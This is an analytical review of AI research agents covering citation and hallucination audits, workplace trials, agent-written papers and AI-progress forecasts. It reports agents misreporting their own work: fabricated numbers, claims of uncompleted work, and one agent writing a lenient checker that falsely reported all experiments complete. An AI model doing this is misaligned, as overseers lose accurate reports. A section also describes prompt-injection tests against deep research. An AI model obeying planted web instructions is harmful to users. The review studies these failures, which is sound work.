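| Codex | 47.4% | 26.6% | 5.2% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek | 45.8% | 35.5% | 7.9% | 1.2% |
| Qwen | 44.0% | 37.4% | 6.7% | 1.2% |
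| Claude | 37.3% | 42.5% | 10.6% | 1.3% |

Only 1 to 2% of claims were refuted, but the memos were long. Codex averaged about 63 claims per memo, of which about one was refuted, and the other agents averaged about one refuted claim in every two memos. Most refuted claims were wrong numbers (61% for Codex, 79% for Claude and 88% for DeepSeek), and one wrong number may matter more to an investor than several vague sentences.

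Between 7 and 12% of claims were refuted or unverified, well below the 22% or more in Zhan and colleagues' audit. Some of this difference is probably due to progress, but Zhan and colleagues deliberately chose questions that cause errors, and an audit of memos can count a claim as partly verified when a stricter audit would fail it.

Comparisons on a single test are better evidence of progress. Without browsing, GPT-5 Thinking made about 85% fewer errors than o3 on FActScore. On the harder questions in HalluHard, also without search, the error rate fell from 64.8% for GPT-5 Thinking to 53.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the best configuration in HalluHard, Opus 4.5 with search, still had an error rate of 30%.

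### Early mistakes and ignored evidence

An agent chooses each step partly from what it has already written, so an early mistake can misdirect the rest of the run. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) sorts failed runs by the earliest stage at which the agent could no longer recover. On BrowseComp, about 78% of failures began while the agent was choosing a search direction. On GAIA, only about 6% did, and more of the failures came when the agent put its findings together. BrowseComp's questions leave many directions open, unlike GAIA's, which usually make clear where to look.

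Zhan and colleagues traced which unsupported claims led to later ones. For Gemini and OpenAI, over 57% of the claims that started such a chain appeared in the first third of the run. This figure somewhat overstates how much more dangerous early mistakes are than later ones, because an early claim has more later steps to affect. For every agent, under 2% of planned actions were built directly on an unsupported claim. Early mistakes do spread, but most unsupported claims in these runs must have arisen in some other way.

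Agents tended to rely on the pages they found first. They used much less new material later in the run, even when the later pages were more relevant to the question. They also favoured information that many pages repeated. Among the most relevant groups of passages, agents ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones. This bias could lead an agent to miss an official correction that appears on one page while dozens of others repeat the old figure.

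Mistakes can also carry over between answers. In the HalluHard conversations, 3 to 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later, because the model's earlier text was part of its input.

### How notes lose their sources

A research agent writes from condensed notes, and each round of condensing can drop a qualification, a date or the link between a fact and the page it came from.

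*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) uses a setup in which citation errors can easily occur. One model plans the work, several others each write a one-page research note, and a writer combines the notes into a report. Each note has its own numbered list of sources, so source 3 in one note may be a different page from source 3 in another. If the writer copies a source number from a note without converting it to the number in the master list, it credits the wrong page. The master list contains web addresses and page titles, and the writer may take information from a title alone. The plan usually has no citations, so the writer usually has no source to attach when it repeats a statement from the plan.

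*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tests a related effect with a small model. How faithfully the model reported its sources depended on how much of their text it could see while writing. At best, the cited source supported about 58% of its cited claims. Seeing more text also didn't make up for poor searching, and one setup that reached 58% found only about 40% of the relevant papers. The experiment used one small model and one collection of papers, so a large commercial agent would probably do better, but the same trade-off should apply whenever a harness shortens the text the model sees while writing.

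### Why agents rarely admit they don't know

Training can teach a model to guess. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points by guessing and 0 by answering "I don't know", so training favours guessing.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If p is the chance of being right and w is the penalty, a guess earns on average

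p − w(1 − p)

which is above zero only when p is greater than w ÷ (1 + w). With a penalty of 1 point, guessing pays only above 50%, and with a penalty of 3 points, only above 75%. The reward that Chu and colleagues used to train their search agent had no such penalty. OpenAI's description of deep research's training doesn't say how the grader scored wrong answers and admissions of ignorance.

Deep research seems to answer too often when it should say it doesn't know. OpenAI tested it on BBQ, a test of social bias in which some questions leave out the information needed to answer them. Deep research correctly answered "unknown" to these 63% of the time, compared with 96% for o1 and 97% for GPT-4o. On questions with a clear answer, it scored 95%. On PersonQA, its correct answers and hallucinations add up to 99%, so it declined almost none of the questions. However, o1 was also a reasoning model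 trained with reinforcement learning, so such training doesn't always cause this problem.

Fan and colleagues found that models often declined to answer questions about made-up artworks or papers but tended to invent details about real, little-known ones. A model may have seen just enough about an obscure paper to guess instead of declining.

Declining more often isn't enough by itself. In a set of 50 questions from Zhan and colleagues, half had no answer. Salesforce's agent correctly reported no answer for 80% of those and Qwen's for 72%, but neither got any of the answerable questions right. Gemini rejected none of the unanswerable questions and solved 12% of the others. OpenAI's agent scored 28% on both kinds. A program that always replied "no answer" would have scored 50% overall, better than all six agents.

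### Web pages that mislead agents

Browsing also exposes a model to people who want to manipulate it. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in a web page or file, hoping the agent will obey them instead of the user. The instructions might make the agent recommend a particular product or reveal private data.

OpenAI tested deep research before and after adding protections against planted instructions to give a fixed answer such as "hacked", name a random location, advertise a website, or translate some text. The totals below are calculated from OpenAI's published rates and combine the five attacks of each type.

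| Type of material | Successful attacks before | Successful attacks after |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 30 of 986 (3.0%) | 1 of 985 (0.1%) |
| Text and images | 18 of 161 (11.2%) | 1 of 181 (0.6%) |

The protections stopped nearly all of these attacks. The improvement probably came from the new safety training, because OpenAI's other main defence wouldn't stop a page from changing the answer. That defence protects private data by barring the agent from visiting addresses it constructs itself. OpenAI wrote the attacks itself and expects some real ones to be more advanced, so the remaining risk from a determined attacker is higher than one in a thousand.

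A page can mislead an agent without hidden instructions by stating something false, which a faithful agent will repeat with an accurate citation. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues cite ClashEval, a 2024 test in which models could abandon correct knowledge for wrong retrieved text more than 60% of the time. Current models may resist better, but a bad page can make the tool gain negative on a question that the model could have answered from memory. The preference for repeated information that Zhan and colleagues observed might also help anyone who publishes the same false claim on many sites.

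### Remedies and their measured effects

More reasoning helps up to a point. On Fan and colleagues' legal questions without search, GPT-5.2's error rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 28.8% at low effort, then was 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% or 46% at every setting. Longer reasoning tends to produce longer answers with more references, and so more chances for error.

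Li, Guan and colleagues blame agents' low citation accuracy on writing a whole report at once from a lot of partly irrelevant evidence. Their system, WebWeaver, splits the work between two agents. Their explanation is plausible, but a fair test would have to compare WebWeaver with a single agent given the same amount of computing.

Adding more checkers does not reliably help. *Beyond Self-Critique* (2026) compares a group of agents that check one another's work with a single model that criticises its own. The hallucination rate was 21.7% for the group and 25.9% for the single model. With only 38 and 34 runs, a difference at least that large would appear about 60% of the time if the two methods were equally good. But the group's reports tied each assertion to a short excerpt from its source, which makes the reports easier for a person to check.

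Automatic checkers also make errors. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) found that only 45 to 51% of the claims flagged by a checking model were real hallucinations. The other flags included mistakes by the checker and differences between versions of the guidelines. Fan and colleagues' judge did better, agreeing with human readers on 88% of its verdicts about whether a source supported a claim. A publisher that deleted every flagged sentence could still lose much correct material.

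Checking claims by hand is slow. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check more than 120 claims from ten answers about research papers. The students agreed on whether a claim was supported in 92.5% of cases, but the work took around ten hours because they had to understand the papers first.

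## Evidence from use at work

Slow checking can use up the time that a research agent saves, so the benefit at work depends on what people do with the draft. The best evidence comes from randomised trials, which assign tools to people at random so that differences in skill and motivation between the groups tend to even out.

### A trial with law students

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, compared o1-preview, an early version of the reasoning model o1, with Vincent AI, a legal search tool. Vincent AI finds relevant legal documents, passes them to a language model, and supplies ready-made prompts. In autumn 2024, 127 law students at two American universities did six assignments of the kind junior lawyers get, such as drafting a persuasive letter or a non-disclosure agreement.

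*The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (Barry and colleagues, 2024), the trial's entry in a public registry, describes the design. A computer sorted the students into three groups. On each of six assignments, one group used o1-preview, one used Vincent AI and one worked without AI, and each group worked in each of these ways twice. Law professors marked the work from 1 to 7 for accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism, and the students reported how many minutes they spent.

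The table gives the results that LawSites (2025) reported. The first two rows compare each tool with working without AI.

| | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, on four of the six assignments | 10% to 28% higher | 8% to 15% higher |
| Time, on five of the six assignments | 12% to 28% less | 14% to 37% less |
| Invented material, total items | 11 | 3 |

The 2025 version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* compared work that students did with Vincent AI, which has legal search, with a model that lacks it, and with no AI. The model without legal search improved the work more than Vincent AI did, partly because it deepened the students' analysis on three assignments. It also led to more fabrications, 11 compared with 3 for Vincent AI. These numbers are small, and if both tools were equally likely to cause fabrications, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. Students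 fabricated about as much with Vincent AI as they did without AI.

Neither tool clearly made the work more accurate overall, though o1-preview did on an assignment about a single document, where the students already had the text they needed.

The trial compared o1-preview without search to Vincent AI, which ran on GPT-4o with legal search. It did not test GPT-4o alone or o1-preview with legal search, so it can't show what search added.

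In an earlier trial, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently. Vincent AI's larger effect on quality might therefore come from its search and prompts. But GPT-4o is a newer model than GPT-4, and the two trials used different assignments.

The headline productivity figures are harder to interpret than the separate figures for quality and time. The 2025 version reported gains of up to 140% for o1-preview. Yet if its largest improvement in quality (28%) and its largest saving in time (28%) had occurred on the same assignment, quality per minute would have risen by only 78% (1.28 ÷ 0.72). The difference probably arises because the researchers divided each student's mark by that student's minutes before averaging, so a few very fast students could raise the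 average a lot. The final version gives a range of 50% to 130%.

The researchers registered the trial about six weeks after it ended, so the registry entry doesn't rule out that they chose some measures after seeing the results. OpenAI and the maker of Vincent AI gave the students free access but did not fund the trial.

Schwarcz has since worked on another randomised trial, which he discusses in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better*. Students who used AI early in a legal task did better later, even after the researchers took the AI away. This is encouraging for people who worry that AI weakens skills, but it doesn't show what search adds to a model.

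A direct test would give some workers a research agent and others the same model with its tools switched off. Neither of the law trials with published quality scores did this, and the systems they tested are much weaker than the agents of late 2026.

### Papers that agents wrote alone

Stronger agents have since attempted much larger jobs. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, tested nine agents on carrying out scientific projects and writing them up as papers. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed the 15 projects, which were follow-ups to their own work that nobody had yet published. One project was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum computing method can tolerate before its output fails.

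Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a detailed description of the task. It could search the web and run experiments with no time limit. If it stopped early, the researchers restarted it up to five times. The nine agents produced 135 papers in all.

The researchers judged every paper on three conditions:

- *Integrity.* The results must match the agent's own records, and the paper must describe the work the agent actually did.
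- *Completeness.* The agent must hand over everything the task called for, such as training logs and a plan written before the final tests.
- *Sufficiency.* The work must meet the standard that the scientist set for a successful follow-up.

No paper met all three conditions, and 114 failed on integrity. The most common faults were a mismatch between the paper and its code (90 papers), numbers that contradicted the records (85) and claims of work the agent had not completed (68). Many had more than one of these faults.

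The rule for meeting a condition was strict, because a paper had to pass every item under it. Based on the published verdicts, each paper had about 18 integrity items. If an agent had a 90% chance of passing each item, independently of the others, only about 15% of its papers would pass all 18. Lee and colleagues also report how many papers passed at least 90% of the items.

| Agent | Integrity items passed | Papers passing every item | Papers passing at least 90% |
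|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 11 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 4 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 6 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Six other agents | 54% to 67% | none | none |

Even under the looser rule, 104 of the 135 papers fail, so the stricter rule explains only a small part of the result. The model made a large difference. In the same harness, Claude Opus 5 passed 60% of the integrity items and Opus 5.5 passed 90%, so the older model's lower score was evidently not due to its tools.

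Longer runs weren't better either, even when Lee and colleagues compared runs by the same agent. The median run took 1.3 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 19.5 hours for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which passed 65% of the integrity items.

The researchers read the records of 64 runs and found that in 58 of them the agent had checked its own work too leniently. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two sizes, but its launch program included them at only one. The agent then wrote a program that checked for completion against the launch list instead of the original plan. This program reported that all 41 experiment runs were complete, although four planned ones had never started.

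GPT-6 Astra, the highest-scoring agent, was also the judge, so it graded its own papers as well as the other agents'. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 papers on integrity. It passed twice as many as GPT-6 Astra had, but ranked the three groups of agents (OpenAI, Anthropic and open-weight) in the same order. The figure of 114 therefore depends partly on the judge, while the large gaps between groups are more reliable.

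Alfaqeeh and colleagues also labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers by hand to see what the faults were. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. An agent might, for example, report a standard deviation as an average. These errors resemble the misattributed citations in research agents' reports. A program that only checks whether a number occurs in the files would accept 87 to 95% of the misattributed numbers.

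In a laboratory, a scientist would probably steer the agents and catch some of these faults before publication. The study shows that agents working alone don't do enough for a scientist to publish the result, but it doesn't measure how useful they are as assistants.

### OpenAI's records of its own research

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimated how often coding agents working without human help finished the tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave them. The figures below, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), group the tasks by how long a person would need to do them.

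| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also depended on the type of work. From August to mid-October, it was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

These figures are estimates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, from September 2026, explains the company's earlier method, which it updated for the November figures. An AI agent classified each session as a success or a failure, and OpenAI excluded sessions whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 of 100 sessions clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the published rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%.

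In the September data, more than half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour group needed at least one human intervention. A rate that counts only unaided successes therefore understates how often researchers get a usable result, and it leaves out the effort they spend to get one.

OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Suppose agents always succeeded on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks. If researchers first delegated only serving tasks and later made monitoring 39% of the total, the success rate would rise from 25% to 46% with no improvement in the agents. A shift that large is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because OpenAI's models improved a good deal in those months. Researchers also delegated more complex work over time, which could hide some of the improvement.

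OpenAI can't tell from the records how much agents sped up its research, because it has no comparison group of similar researchers working without them. Its researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but they also had more computing power than before. The company could learn more by withholding agents from a random selection of tasks and comparing the time taken and the results with those of the other tasks.

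The figures also don't measure how much tools add. A model without tools can't monitor a training run, so its success rate would be zero by design. The increase since March could come from better models, better harnesses or a different choice of tasks.

OpenAI studied its own staff and products and has a commercial interest in a good result, but it also published unflattering findings. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), people OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". But in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the agents for three months. This shows researchers value the agents highly, but people can misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

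Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised, and Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the figure. OpenAI's figure measures something different, so subtracting one percentage from the other would be meaningless. Writers such as Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, already use OpenAI's data to dispute forecasts of AI progress.

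### Two consulting reports

In July 2025 the Australian government published a 237-page report on its welfare system that it had paid the consulting firm Deloitte about $290,000 to write. A researcher noticed that the report cited academic papers that don't exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte agreed to a refund and acknowledged in a corrected version that it had used generative AI (Fortune, 2025).

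KPMG, another large consulting firm, withdrew a report on AI agents after GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, examined the report's sources. Only five of the 45 citations accurately pointed to real sources, according to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*. The bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London all disputed the report's descriptions of how they used AI.

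GPTZero counted 40 citation titles as fake. But The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies* describes most of the citations as loose paraphrases, so some may refer to real documents under altered titles. GPTZero also benefits commercially from finding such errors, although the Financial Times checked these ones independently.

Neither case is known to have involved a research agent. Deloitte disclosed using tools built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, but that doesn't show whether the tools searched the web. The Decoder suggests that careless use of AI search may have caused KPMG's errors, which is plausible but unproven. According to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*, KPMG said that it was investigating and that it expects staff to check content and verify sources.

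The two cases also don't show how common such failures are, because reports with invented sources make the news and accurate reports written with the same tools don't. The cases do show that serious errors can pass through a large firm's review and reach a client or the public.

### What checking costs

A firm that wants to avoid such errors has to check its citations. The time a person spends on an agent's report is roughly

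reading time + number of citations × (time per check + share faulty × time per repair)

Suppose a report would take eight hours (480 minutes) to write by hand. The agent produces it in a few minutes while the person does something else, and reading the draft takes 30 minutes. It has 45 citations, as KPMG's report did. Each check takes 5 minutes, about the rate at which Fan and colleagues' students worked through research papers. A fifth of the citations are faulty, in line with the audits of research agents, and each repair takes 15 minutes. The total is

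30 + 45 × (5 + 0.2 × 15) = 390 minutes

The agent has then saved 90 minutes, or 19%. Changing the assumptions gives very different results:

| Situation | Person's time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 30 min | 450 min |
| 5-minute checks, no faults | 255 min | 225 min |
| 5-minute checks, 5% faulty | 289 min | 191 min |
| 5-minute checks, 20% faulty | 390 min | 90 min |
| 1-minute checks, 20% faulty | 210 min | 270 min |
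| 10-minute checks, 20% faulty | 615 min | 135 min lost |

Even if the agent makes no mistakes, checking its work takes up half the time it could save, because the user doesn't know in advance that the work is correct. Cutting the time per check from 5 minutes to 1 saves more time than cutting the error rate from 20% to 5%. An agent that shows the exact passage behind each statement could therefore help users more than one that is only more accurate.

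Long reports save the least time. If each citation takes 5 minutes to check and 20% are faulty, the time saved disappears at about 56 citations. Reports from GPT-5's deep research mode averaged around 198 citations in the DeepTRACE audit, and checking them all would take about 26 hours. However, a person would rarely cite that many sources, so such a report may also contain more than one written by hand in eight hours.

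Checking a random sample takes less time. If nine of the 45 citations are faulty, checking ten takes 50 minutes and has a 92% chance of finding at least one fault. A sample that size will therefore usually show that the report needs a full check, but on average it finds only two of the nine faults. If only one citation is faulty, the sample will miss it 78% of the time. Sampling may be good enough for an internal briefing, but one invented quotation from a judge can discredit a report to a government.

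## What the gains imply about the pace of AI progress

The need for checking limits what a firm gains from today's research agents. Forecasts of AI progress depend more on how fast such systems improve, and some forecasters count gains from tools as a reason to expect rapid change. The inference has four premises:

1. Tools give large gains.
2. The gains come soon after developers train a model, and cheaply.
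3. More gains of this kind remain.
4. They add to the growth that comes from better models.

If tools give large gains with few added resources, existing models can do more than they show in tests without tools. This is a reason to expect faster progress next year only if tools will bring further gains and better models won't make those gains redundant.

### Tool gains beside the growth of models

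On Humanity's Last Exam, o1 scored 9.1% without tools. About a year and a half later, R&D World reported that Claude Mythos 5 scored 59.0% without tools, a rise of 50 points, or about 2.8 points a month. The exam's makers had kept only questions that o1 failed, which could exaggerate the rise, but starting from o3 gives the same monthly rate (38.7 points in 14 months). Tools added 3 to 13 points to any one model, so on this exam they added as much as one to five months of improvement in the models themselves.

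The published scores also show how long a model with tools stayed ahead of models without them. Thirteen models have full-exam scores both with and without tools. For five of them, the table lists the first of the 13 whose score without tools matched that model's score with tools.

| Model with tools | Score | First to match it without tools | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (Apr 2025) | 24.9% | Grok 4, 25.4% | 3 |
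| Grok 4 (Jul 2025) | 38.6% | Claude Opus 4.6, 40.0% | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Nov 2025) | 45.8% | Claude Mythos Preview, 56.8% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | 53.1% | Claude Mythos Preview, 56.8% | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 (Mar 2026) | 52.1% | Claude Mythos Preview, 56.8% | 1 |

None of the 13 has matched Mythos Preview's 64.7% without tools. Claude Fable 5.1 came closest with 60.9%. Errors in the answer key may be limiting scores at that level.

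The comparison understates what tools can add, because the exam suits closed-book answering and its makers removed questions that people could easily look up, so search helps less. On BrowseComp, letting Claude Opus 5 search for 25 turns instead of one added 53 points, more than the whole rise from o1 to Mythos 5. A model without tools also can't run experiments.

Work that needs tools matters more than exams for forecasting automated research. METR tracks such work with a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) puts the horizon at about 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Most of these tasks involve running code, so both models had tools. Adding tools therefore can't explain the doubling, although better use of them could.

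Training with tools may also have raised the models' scores without tools. A model that runs its own code in training gets immediate feedback when a calculation is wrong, and it might then avoid the same mistake when it reasons in text alone. Ma and colleagues' image models kept most of their improvement with the tool switched off, but models trained without the tool did about as well. Developers haven't published a control like this for the models in the table.

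From o1 without tools to Mythos 5 with tools, the score rose by 55.4 points. Switching on the tools added 5.5 of those points, and the other 49.9 came from growth in the score without tools. If training with tools also produced a fifth of that growth, tools would account for 28% of the whole rise. They would account for half only if training with tools produced about 44% of that growth, which is possible, but there is no published evidence for it so far.

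### What the gains cost

The second premise holds up better for building a system with tools than for running one. Toolformer needed very little extra training to use its tools, and OpenAI put search and Python into a general model ten weeks after launching deep research. But a research agent's user pays for the extra work on every question. Those 25 turns of search on BrowseComp cost about seven times as much as a single turn.

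A forecast that assumes millions of agents at work has to include this cost. The cost may fall, since prices for a given level of ability tend to drop over time, and a better harness can even save money, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

### One gain or many

Giving a model a browser is a one-time change. If scores without tools rise by b points a month and tools add a fixed g points, each future score arrives g ÷ b months earlier. If tools add 8 points and scores rise by 2.8 points a month, that is about three months. The rate of progress increases only if g keeps growing.

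The gain from tools grew for OpenAI's models on Humanity's Last Exam. Between o3 and GPT-5.4, eleven months apart, the score without tools rose by 19.5 points and the gain from tools rose by 7.7, which accounts for 28% of the rise in the score with tools. For Anthropic's models, the gain from tools shrank by 9 points between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.1, though the faulty answer key may explain that.

A newer model can get more out of an unchanged tool, as Opus 4.6 did with the cropping tool. Developers can also let models work longer or in groups. In the BrowseComp scores that R&D World collected, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a group, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.3% and 88.5%. For Opus 4.8, working as a group added slightly more than replacing it with a single Mythos 5 agent would have (4.2 points against 3.7), though a group usually uses more computing power.

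Newer models also build their own tools. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs while playing ARC-AGI-3's games. In a maze game with guards, the model wrote a program to find its way, then added one for the combat rules and one for patrol movements. It used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened on the board.

Code execution is a better reason than search to expect continuing gains, because a model can write better programs as it improves. But ARC Prize gives no score for the runs that used code, and there was little left to gain, because GPT-6 Astra had already come close to a perfect score without running code once the harness kept its earlier reasoning. Even its plain notes worked somewhat like a tool. It invented a shorthand for them, in which "extend8 to3" records one move of a mechanism in a longer plan.

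### Counting the same gain twice

The fourth premise fails if a forecaster adds tool gains to a trend that already includes them. Aschenbrenner counted "unhobbling" separately from growth in computing and better algorithms. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) instead extrapolates METR's time horizon for coding tasks. The systems that set that trend already use tools, so adding a separate gain for tools would count it twice.

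The two kinds of growth also can't simply be added together. A better model may use a tool more skilfully, as GPT-5 did when Chen and colleagues gave it a better search engine. Or it may need the tool less, because it has learned the facts or can do the calculation without it. The tools that added 13 points to one model's score may therefore add more or less to its successor's.

### The case for very short timelines

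The forecasters who now expect the fastest progress rely mainly on signs that AI is speeding up AI research. Tool gains support their case indirectly, since an agent that couldn't run code would be of little use to a research team. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes this connection explicitly when he observes that many of an AI researcher's tasks, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, take a person a few hours and so fall within the time horizon of current systems.

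The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). As Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, summarise it, Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. They estimate that AI alone speeds up progress 1.7 times. (If 80% means a share on a logarithmic scale, the factor is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.)

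The update's unanimous forecast is now a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. This means roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Its simpler extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Its full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027.

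These forecasts have changed substantially. In December 2025, the group's new model put full automation of coding about 3 to 5 years later than its previous model did. A few months later, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration the group now infers from METR's report.

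Other measures showed slower progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and Lifland and Kokotajlo later put the figure at around 75%. METR's estimate implies a research speed-up five months ahead of the same scenario. Both can be true, because a speed-up that began recently would take time to show in total progress. However, the November forecast relies heavily on a single report.

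Outsiders can't fully check that report because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would require. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the report or see the redacted parts. Her argument goes as follows:

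1. A model's capability depends on training computing and on better methods. To double overall progress through methods alone, methods must improve about 2 to 3 times as fast.
2. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour. Labour must therefore become 2² to 3², or 4 to 9, times as productive.
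3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. This brings the figure to perhaps 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report about a 12-fold speed-up, close to Cotra's figure. She argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The match between 10 and 12 is weaker support than it looks. The second step uses a square because it assumes that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour counted for only a third, the requirement would be a cube, or 8 to 27 times. Self-reports are also unreliable. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey about the use of its models and concluded that the results provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

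Cotra's third step also contains the main objection to her conclusion, which is that the acceleration fades if ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That is a reason to take the forecast seriously, but a bottleneck might become visible only once research has sped up further.

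### Reliability and judgement

Sceptics doubt that rising scores will turn into dependable work. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96 to 98% of single attempts right, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and close variants of a question.

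Kelly and colleagues at Google do not forecast timelines, but they argue that many automated workflows can include a model only if people are confident it will finish without failures. Small error rates matter more in long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time would complete 20 steps without a mistake only 54% of the time.

That calculation is too pessimistic for an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes. The test also overstates how often models fail on ordinary easy questions, because it was built only from starting prompts that at least one of five models had failed. Kelly and colleagues also tested the models without tools. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and a cropping tool might fix some of those. Still, self-correction is not yet reliable, since the agents in Lee and colleagues' study usually checked their own work too leniently.

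Judgement may be a harder limit, because reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. In November 2026, METR added more open-ended tasks to its tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that the models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told reporters he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

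The AI Futures Project's model already accounts for this by tracking "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, separately from coding. A straight-line extrapolation of research taste reaches the superhuman researcher level by the end of 2027. But in the median run behind the February 2027 date, AI already had the taste of a median human researcher in September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with METR's result. However, designing evaluations is only one kind of research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested public models, while Anthropic's researchers can use stronger internal ones.

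### Learning on the job and slow adoption

A new employee learns a firm's habits over months, but a model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, and written notes replace only part of that learning. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update, even Kokotajlo, who is unimpressed by most claims about the limits of current methods, named continual learning and learning from less data as two especially plausible limits.

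*My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptical piece, predicts that language models will plateau and that most breakthroughs will come from better memory, reasoning and agency, with better tool use in coding. On this view, tools keep progress going after the models stall. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam are evidence against that so far, since most of the rise came without tools. A sceptic could answer that exam scores are a poor measure of general intelligence.

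Epoch AI has tried to test real work more directly by giving models its own staff's tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In a later round of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, Hong (2026) found that none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. The tasks and grading have changed since a smaller trial in February, in which AI failed every task, so the difference in results doesn't measure a rate of progress.

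Adoption could also be slow. Hong and colleagues observe that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers the newest Claude almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but adds that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

Revenue growth suggests that AI adoption is speeding up. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026 at the time of writing. Revenue measures customers' willingness to pay rather than any increase in what they produce.

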